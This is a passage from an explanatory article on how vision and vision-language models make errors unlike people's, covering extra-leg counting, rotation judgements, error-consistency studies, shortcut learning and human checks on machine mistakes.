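Wasif and colleagues name the products but not the model versions, so it is unclear how far their results apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The other studies did not test those models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The most recent commercial models they tested were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The 77.4% for Seed2.0 Pro shows that the bias can shrink considerably.

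### Why the usual answer wins

The tendency follows from weighing the evidence in a picture against what is common:

odds of five legs = odds before seeing the picture × strength of the evidence

Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 dogs in the training data have four legs and one has five. Suppose also that the information the model extracts from a picture is 100 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The odds of five legs are then 100 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%, so "four" is by far the better answer. If the information were a million times as likely with five legs, the probability of five legs would rise to about 99%.

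No one programs this calculation into a model, but training rewards probabilities that roughly follow it, as with the pig drawn from the side. When the model represents the visual evidence weakly, it gives the answer that was most frequent in training. Without a picture, it has no visual evidence and gives its default answers, as the three models did with 0, 90 and 180 degrees.

This account also fits the difference between missing and extra parts. The model can detect an extra ear, but a missing leg leaves only a gap, which could also mean that the leg is hidden behind another.

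If that explanation is right, making the animal harder to recognise should help, as long as its legs remain visible, because the model would be less likely to default to four. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by blurring everything except the counted parts. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points and the share of answers giving the usual count fell by 4.8. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small, perhaps because the model could still recognise the animal from the visible parts. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the model evidently recognises the animal from the picture.

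### Image encoder or language model?

A typical vision-language model has two main parts. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns them into vectors, and a language model uses the vectors and the question to produce an answer. Information about the fifth leg could be missing from the vectors, or it could be present without affecting the answer.

To find out whether the image encoder or the language model is at fault, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the answer from the model's internal numbers. Vo and colleagues' probe could tell the number of legs from the encoder's output with 95.26% accuracy, which suggests that the language model is mostly at fault. But the probe was trained on exactly this question, so its success does not prove that the language model could use the same information. If the pictures with extra legs also contained traces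 of editing, the probe might have learned to detect those instead.

Errors about angles seem to come from both the encoder and the language model. *Rotated, but How Far?* tested the encoders with probes, scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probes scored about 98 for whether the object had turned, 28 to 30 for whether the turn was small, medium or large, and 15 to 20 for the exact angle. Much of the detail is therefore lost, or at least hard to extract, before the language model begins.

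The researchers also probed the language model's last layer, just before the answer. When classifying turns as small, medium or large, the probe beat the model's own answer by 17 to 19 points, so the model was not using information it contained. For exact angles, the probe and the model were almost equally accurate. When they decoded rough information about the rotation from the encoder and gave it to the model as text, average accuracy across their eight tasks rose by 8 to 13 points.

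Alzahrani and colleagues studied attention, the weights that determine how much each image patch influences the answer. In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the counted parts received 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. This is only a correlation, so they also tried increasing the attention to those parts. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. The average gap in accuracy between normal and altered pictures was 42 points, so a lack of attention, at least of the kind they could correct, explains only a small part of that gap.

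In fast mode, Claude got every letter wrong on the eye chart of upward letters but 98.7% right on the mixed charts, which presumably included upward letters too. Its encoder must therefore have distinguished upward letters at least some of the time, unless the model had learned the answers to a standard mixed chart. In an earlier test that bypassed the chat product, Claude scored 98.6% when its instructions explained how to work out the direction from the letter's shape and 50.1% without the explanation, which also suggests that the problem was converting the shape into a word. In the chat product, however, the same explanation lowered Claude's accuracy by 8 to 9 points, and the study does not establish why.

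Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, asked nine open models what a short string of characters would look like upside down. Most could read both the original and the rotated string, but the best model predicted the rotated string from the original only 6% of the time. Models also struggled when the researchers typed the string into the question instead of showing a picture, so the image encoder can't be the only cause.

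*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related test that seems to show models repeating what the camera sees, but its scoring is flawed. Researchers showed 103 models photographs of a toy monkey behind a card, which read "81" in one example, and asked what the monkey saw. About 76% of the answers gave the text as the camera saw it. The researchers counted the text turned upside down as correct, but the card was standing upright, so the monkey would see the back of the card, or a mirror image if the ink showed through.

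The evidence that errors come from the language side is strongest for counting a few large parts, such as legs. The encoder also causes errors with fine differences in angle.

### Typos and extra legs

People make this kind of error too. A proofreader can miss a repeated "the" because the sentence makes sense without it. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah. In both cases, people recognise something familiar and fill in the rest from memory.

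Someone glancing at a photograph of a dog might also miss a fifth leg, but people asked to count the legs usually get it right. Vo and colleagues found that people could count them almost perfectly after looking for two seconds, though under time limits their accuracy across all the tasks ranged from about 45% to 96%.

Alzahrani and colleagues report 97.5% accuracy for people, but they based that figure on the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, so it is less informative about individuals. If each person were right only 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time.

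The question helps because counting the legs makes a person look at each one in turn and keep a tally, which they needn't do to recognise a dog. If they count five, they have reason to look again, because that conflicts with what they know about dogs. Looking again can also add evidence. If each independent look multiplies the odds of five legs over four by 100, three looks multiply them by a million, enough to outweigh the rarity of five-legged dogs in the earlier example.

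Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures had been altered and told them to count only what they saw. This raised the models' average accuracy on the altered pictures from 49.5% to 53.8%. People's accuracy hardly changed, because they were already counting what they saw.

A model that reasons for longer usually uses the same image vectors, so it gets no new evidence from the picture. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. A model with tools for cropping and enlarging a picture can look at it again, much as a person does. But o4-mini used its tools on only about 30% of the questions, and having them raised its accuracy from 23% to 25%.

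## What the cases share, where they differ, and what they show about understanding

Training data played some part in all six cases, but in different ways, and newer models have reduced some of the failures much more than others.

| Case | What was unusual in the image | What a person does | Best-supported cause | Effect of larger or newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | Two dark-skinned people, probably in dim light | Sees two people | Data: too few photos of Black people; the objective also ignored harm | Unknown, because Google withholds the label |
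| Tests of animal labels | Often nothing except a tight crop around the face | Sees a person | Label set for the highest rates; probably data for the gap between skin tones | Mixed: no animal labels from DINOv2, no steady fall among larger CLIP models |
| Photo classifiers given drawings | No colour, texture or background | Usually recognises the object | Data: too few drawings; reliance on texture made it worse | Reduced in CLIP and other newer models |
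| The pig in Quick, Draw! | A side view that few players seem to draw | Probably sees a pig | Data: probably the mix of views | No published test |
| Objects in unusual poses | An angle that photographers rarely choose | Names nearly all of them, given time | Data: too few such views | Almost gone in the best models |
| Dogs with five legs | One detail that contradicts what is usual | Counts five when asked | Data: the usual answer outweighs the visual evidence | Uneven: recent models score from 21% to 77% |

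The Google Photos and Quick, Draw! errors both involved images that were probably rare in the training data, but rare for different reasons. Former Google employees said the company had put too few photos of Black people in its collection, so a collection closer to what users photographed should have helped. Quick, Draw! learned from its players' drawings. If few players drew pigs from the side, the collection reflected their habits accurately, and another million drawings would contain about the same share of side views. To improve recognition of side views, Google would have to depart from those habits deliberately, by collecting more side views or giving them more weight in training.

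An ordinary accuracy test could also miss the network's difficulty with pigs drawn from the side. Suppose again that 10% of players draw pigs this way, and that the network recognises 20% of those drawings and 90% of the others. Its accuracy on a random sample of new pigs is then 83%, even though it fails to recognise four out of five side views.

The two cases also differ in how much an error matters. When Quick, Draw! calls a pig a dog, the player loses one round. Other mistakes in the game matter about as much, so an objective that counts all mistakes equally suits it well. The same objective suits a photo tagger badly, because some wrong labels are insulting. Even if Google's collection had matched its users exactly, Black people would have been a minority in it, and ordinary training would have treated an insulting label as one error among many.

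### Do people and machines fail on the same images?

These cases are a biased sample of machine errors, because most of them became known for mistakes that people would not make. A classifier that confuses a violin with a viola, as a person might, attracts little attention. Researchers have to count all of a system's errors to find out how human-like they are in general, and error consistency is a measure designed for this.

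Geirhos and colleagues introduced the score in *Beyond accuracy*, using data from ten people and 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet. The networks tended to fail on the same images as one another, but not on the same images as people. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, which is modelled on the primate visual system and, like the brain, sends signals back to earlier layers. The table gives scores for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

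| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was at the time a leading model on Brain-Score, but its errors were no more like people's than those of ResNet-50, an ordinary photo classifier. AlexNet, from 2012, made errors slightly more like people's than either did. A network's design seemed to make little difference. On another set of pictures, the errors of an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network had a similarity score of 0.793.

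However, the low scores with people exaggerate the difference. An answer counted as right only if it matched the shape, so people, who nearly always went by shape, were far more accurate than networks that went by texture. If people are right on 80% of the pictures and a network on 20%, the score between them cannot exceed 0.12, even if people are right on every picture that the network gets right.

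Silhouettes provide a fairer comparison, because people were right on 75% of them and the networks on 54% on average, which allows a score of up to about 0.56. Networks that were better at classifying ordinary photographs also tended to make more human-like errors on the silhouettes, a relationship that accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the scores. The gap was therefore already narrowing in 2020, but only for silhouettes, since line drawings and the mismatched pictures showed no such trend.

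Klein and colleagues later examined how much of this could be due to chance by repeatedly resampling the data from a larger benchmark with 52 networks and 17 kinds of altered image. People's errors still resembled one another's more than they resembled any network's, but most differences between individual networks could have been due to chance. Each network's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, and on Brain-Score any of the top ten could have been the second-best. Even with 400 images, the interval for a single pair of observers can span about 0.2. Showing that one model is more human-like than another therefore takes much more data than showing that people and networks differ.

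By 2025 the best networks had caught up with people on badly damaged pictures. In LAION-C, Li and colleagues used six artificial kinds of damage, such as replacing each tile of a photograph with another picture of similar colour, or covering most of a photograph with small patches cut from others. The most accurate network identified 67.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 55.2% for the best of the 19 people and 47.0% for the average person. On the pictures covered with patches, the same network scored 53.4% and the average person 29.1%. Li and colleagues suspect that some networks recognise these pictures from the bits of background still visible, which would be an effective shortcut.

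Error consistency between the models and people was at most about 0.45, and Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. Their evidence is weak because each picture had only one human viewer, so the study did not measure how consistent people's errors are with each other. A score of 0.45 would be low if two people would have scored 0.9 with each other on these pictures, but close to the maximum one could expect if they would have scored 0.5.

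### Two results from 2026 that seem to conflict

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared 31 models with people in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* and found that none approached the ceiling. They used existing data on 14 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and low contrast, each at several strengths. Because a given setting for blur may be much harder for people than the same setting for noise, they grouped the pictures by how far people's accuracy fell. They left out pictures on which people did no better than chance.

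CLIP and BLIP, the vision-language models in the study, resembled people most consistently. Convolutional networks made fairly human-like errors on mildly distorted pictures, but their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under strong blur or noise. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, did worse than convolutional networks on mild distortions and better on strong ones. A test at a single level of difficulty could therefore put either type ahead.

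Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong label, which error consistency ignores. On some mild distortions, several models gave the same wrong label as a person almost as often as another person did. A slightly damaged picture can suggest a particular wrong answer, often the same one to people and to a model. So some machine errors are reasonable, even when models and people do not fail on the same pictures overall.

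Athreya and Malladi (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *More Accurate, Less Human*, using 80 silhouettes of objects and animals. They compared the answers of 45 models with the recorded answers of ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the average person, and four of these reached the ceiling of 0.489. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of the ceiling.

| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
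|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

Both results can be true because the studies tested different models on different pictures. The four models that reached the ceiling are commercial chat models, and Xu and colleagues tested none of them. The older types of model in both studies, such as ResNet-50 and CLIP, fell short in both.

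The kind of picture probably matters too. A silhouette removes texture and interior detail but leaves the outline, so a model has to rely on the outline, as people do. Blur and noise damage several kinds of information, and a model may use whatever remains, including details that people ignore. In 2020, better networks already made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on the other kinds of picture.

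Some of the four models may also have scored above the ceiling partly by chance. If GPT-5.5 had made one more mistake, on a silhouette that all ten people recognised, its score would have fallen by about 0.025, to just below the ceiling. GPT-5.4 Pro's score is only 0.004 above the ceiling, and it leaves out six silhouettes for which the model gave no usable answer. With 45 models in the comparison, a few are likely to score higher than they would on a new set of pictures.

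Claude Opus 4.6 has a larger margin, but Athreya and Malladi treat it as on par with people because its confidence interval includes the ceiling. The ceiling is an average of the scores for pairs of people, which ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. When the researchers compared each person with the other nine, the most typical person scored 0.616, slightly higher than Opus 4.6.

Newer models' errors were not reliably closer to people's, either. Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Opus 4.6, but its errors were much less like people's, so greater capability does not seem to make a model's errors more human automatically. The results support only the claim that a few recent models fail on much the same silhouettes as people do.

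### How blurring a picture makes a model more human-like

A model's score can also depend on how much detail it receives. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test pictures before a CLIP-type model classified them, without retraining the model.

| Measure | Model, original pictures | Model, blurred pictures | People |
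|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency with people | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Choice of shape over texture | 60% | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 72% | 72% |

Blurring reduced the gap in error consistency from 0.15 to 0.06. It worked for nearly all the models that Wolff and colleagues tried, but too much blur made the errors less human-like again.

The likely reason is that people in these experiments saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. In that time, the eye and the early stages of vision pass on little fine detail, whereas a model normally receives every pixel. Wolff and colleagues also tried a filter based on measurements of how well people detect fine patterns in a brief glimpse, and it raised the score almost as much as the best blur did. Part of the apparent difference in how people and models recognise objects therefore came from a difference in the detail they received. The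 researchers did not test whether blurring would also raise the score when people look for longer.

High accuracy also limits the score, which falls to 0 for a model that makes no mistakes. Wolff and colleagues calculated that, with the human answers in this benchmark, the highest possible score is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of about 67%. A more accurate model would be right on pictures that people get wrong, and this would lower its score.

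Lower accuracy does not seem to fully explain why blurring helped. If one observer is right on 78% of pictures and another on 72%, their score can be as high as 0.84, so the original accuracy allowed a score well above 0.28. This is only a rough check, because the averages cover many kinds of picture, and accuracy may differ more on some of them.

### The case that machines learn shortcuts

A model could make the same errors as people on silhouettes and still have learned nothing about dogs except their outline. The dispute over whether such systems understand what they label is therefore mainly about what else they have learned.

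*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many strange failures have the same origin. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use where the shapes were and ignore what they looked like.

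Nothing in the training pictures favoured a rule based on shape, because position predicted the label just as well. A rule based on size would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. A person assumes shape is what matters because people usually name things by their shape, but nothing in the pictures or labels conveys that assumption. An ordinary test set cannot reveal the problem, because developers usually take it from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same shortcut.

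This also happens outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal marker in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Geirhos and colleagues adapt the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice about animals and recommend not crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results.

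Of the six cases, the models that judged how far an object had turned provide the clearest support, because they gave nearly the same mix of answers without the photographs. The models that counted legs correctly only on normal animals are another good example. The preference for texture also fits, as does the explanation that Google's tagger treated a dark face as evidence for "gorilla", though nobody at Google has confirmed that explanation.

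Shortcuts explain the failures on turned objects less well. A classifier that has never seen a chair from below may not have learned what one looks like from there. If we call its reliance on the usual outline a shortcut, we could explain almost any failure under new conditions the same way. The idea is most useful when it helps us predict a failure. For example, anyone who knew that all the stars were in two corners could have predicted the result of moving them.

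People and animals take shortcuts too, like machines. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour, even though rats see colour poorly, but were actually smelling the paint. A student who memorises a chapter can likewise do better in a multiple-choice exam than one who understands it. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they can still recognise a cow on a beach because they know other things about cows.

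In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) try to specify that other knowledge. They argue that people build models of the world in which objects have parts, physical forces act on them, and other people have goals. In one of their examples, a program captioned a photograph of a plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac. It had recognised the airplane but not what was happening to it. On this view, more labelled pictures will not be enough, because a label only names a thing and doesn't explain how it works.

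The pig example fits this argument well, since people can work out an unfamiliar view from what they know of the animal's shape. The turned objects support it less clearly. VGGT, the network trained on several views of each scene, compared unfamiliar shapes from different angles as well as people did, although no one had programmed it with a theory of solid objects. Knowledge of three-dimensional shape seems to matter, as Lake and colleagues would expect, but a network can learn much of it from suitable images.

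### The case that a test can hide what a machine knows

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, warns against inferring too much from a machine's mistakes. The paper draws on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A person who loses track of a very long spoken sentence still knows the grammar of the language, and can show it by reading the sentence slowly. Firestone argues that the same distinction should apply to machines, and that a fair comparison gives people and machines similar limits and similar tasks.

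Several results in the six cases support this. CLIP gave young children far fewer harmful labels once "child" was on its list, and classifiers did better on ObjectNet once Borji had cropped the photographs to the object. The blurred pictures may be the best example. With the fine texture gone, the CLIP-type model chose shape over texture 96% of the time, so it could already recognise those shapes, even though it often relied on texture when both were available.

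The objection is weaker in other cases. Google Photos mislabelled ordinary snapshots of the kind it was built to sort, so no artificial test was hiding its ability. Researchers tried to make the task with the altered animals easier by warning the models about the changes, but this helped only a little.

The harder cases are those where a network contains information it does not use, such as the number of legs a probe could read from an image encoder. Whether this counts as competence depends on how much help one allows. A reasonable rule is to count an ability if the system shows it as soon as someone removes an obstacle, without teaching it anything new. By that rule, the blurred pictures show a real ability to recognise shapes. The probe does not show that the models can count legs, because the probe itself had to be trained. The photo network that recognised drawings after researchers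 retrained its later layers is in between.

#### Guessing a machine's mistake

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, tested whether machine errors are as incomprehensible as they look. They used adversarial images, which researchers design to make a classifier give a wrong label. Some look like abstract patterns to people, yet a network may confidently label one "school bus". In one experiment, people saw 48 such images and chose which of two labels they thought the machine had given. They were right about 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

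The result suggests that many of these labels have some basis in the picture. Yellow and black stripes look a little like part of a school bus. A network that has to choose from a fixed list may pick "school bus" because nothing on the list means "stripes that resemble a school bus". A person can make that distinction and would normally call the picture a pattern.

In *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed data on whether people agree with neural networks about adversarial images, and ran further experiments. They found that agreement was weaker than it had seemed and depended on which images and alternative labels people saw. For some kinds of adversarial image, people did not agree with the networks at all.

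People can also guess a machine's label without being inclined to give it themselves. Someone told that a classifier had mistaken a rotated stretcher for something else might well guess "matchstick" from its thin legs, but would still see a stretcher. In the Google Photos case, a person could guess the label from knowing the racist insult, without seeing a resemblance in the photograph. Zhou and Firestone's experiment is therefore good evidence that some odd errors follow from visible features, but weak evidence that people and machines recognise objects in the same way.

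#### What the cases support

Each side is right about different cases. Older photo classifiers and the current models that misjudge angles often give the right answer for a reason that fails in other situations, which is what people usually mean by pattern matching without understanding. The high rates at which CLIP gave people animal labels are weaker evidence of what it has learned, because the label set and the scoring rule produced many of the errors.

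Understanding can also be partial. A model may recognise a chair from below but be unable to say how far the chair has been turned. People's understanding is uneven too, but their abilities are more closely connected. Someone who can count the legs of a four-legged dog can also count those of a five-legged one, whereas a model's success on the first task is poor evidence that it will succeed on the second. A good test of understanding therefore changes one thing that matters, such as the number of legs, and checks whether the answer changes with it.

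### Checking machines that make unfamiliar mistakes

The difference between human and machine errors matters in practice because many safeguards are designed for human mistakes. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give several examples in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, 2025). Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes when they do the same task too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that surgeons operate on the correct one, and count the instruments afterwards.

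Such safeguards work because people can roughly predict when others will go wrong. People tend to make mistakes at the limits of their knowledge or when they are tired or distracted, and they often admit when they don't know something. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes lack these warning signs. A model can fail on an easy question after answering a hard one, and its wrong answers can be stated as confidently as its right ones. A supervisor who saw Google Photos recognise a graduation would have had no reason to suspect that it could not recognise two friends at a concert.

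They write mainly about language models, and say that the mistakes come at seemingly random times and do not cluster around particular topics. The image errors in the six cases are more regular, and are concentrated on people with darker skin, rare angles and unusual numbers of legs. Someone who knows what the training data contained can predict many of these errors. A tester who judges by what people find easy will look in the wrong places, and needs instead to choose pictures by what was probably rare in training, even if they look too easy to be worth testing.

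Schneier and Sanders suggest that developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for example by penalising incomprehensible ones more heavily. They also suggest inventing new checks that suit machines, such as asking a model the same question in several ways and combining the answers. This would be harder to do with a person, who would soon get annoyed by the repetition.

Asking a model the same question in several ways helps only if its errors vary with the wording. If a model is right 70% of the time and is asked each question in three ways, the majority answer will be right 78% of the time when the errors are independent, but still only 70% when the model makes the same mistake however the question is worded. The leg-counting models are closer to the second case, since replacing an animal's name with the word "animal" made almost no difference to their answers. Adding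 a second network may not help much either, because different networks often fail on the same images.

#### Why different mistakes can be useful

A person who makes different mistakes from the machine can catch errors that another machine would miss. Suppose two observers are each right on 80% of pictures, and the pair fails only when both are wrong. The table shows how accurate such a pair could be, using the error consistency that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 on the mismatched pictures.

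| Pair | Error consistency | Both wrong | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 0.71 | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Two people | 0.33 | 9.3% | 90.7% |
| A person and a network | 0.07 | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Real pairs will do less well, because they need a way to decide whom to believe when they disagree. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) developed a statistical method for this in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity*. People and five convolutional networks sorted photographs with added noise into 16 categories. The method combined each person's answer and stated confidence (low, medium or high) with a network's score for every category. It also took into account which categories people and networks each tended to confuse.

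A person combined with a network could do better than two people or two networks, even when one partner was less accurate than the other, as long as the difference was not too large. The less closely the person's confidence was related to the network's, the larger that difference could be. Asking people how confident they were also improved the results, which makes sense because a hesitant answer should count for less.

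Making machine errors more human-like, as proposed, would make them easier to anticipate, but a person checking the machine would also be more likely to make the same ones. In the calculation above, if the network's errors came to resemble a person's as closely as another person's do, the highest possible accuracy would fall from 94.9% to 90.7%. Whether predictable errors or different errors are more useful depends on the task. A radiologist who looks at every scan benefits from a program that detects different things, but a driver who has to take over at short notice may benefit more from a car whose mistakes are predictable.

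A human check is also practical only if someone can look at the pictures. Checking the 6 billion photos that people upload to Google Photos daily would take more than 200,000 people, each checking one photo a second for eight hours a day. The app could instead send checkers only the photos it was about to label "gorilla". The tagger in the earlier example applied that label to about 9,050 of a billion photos, and at that rate there would be about 54,000 to check each day, or 15 hours of work for one person. But the checkers would be strangers looking at private photographs, and few users would accept that in order to find their pictures of gorillas.
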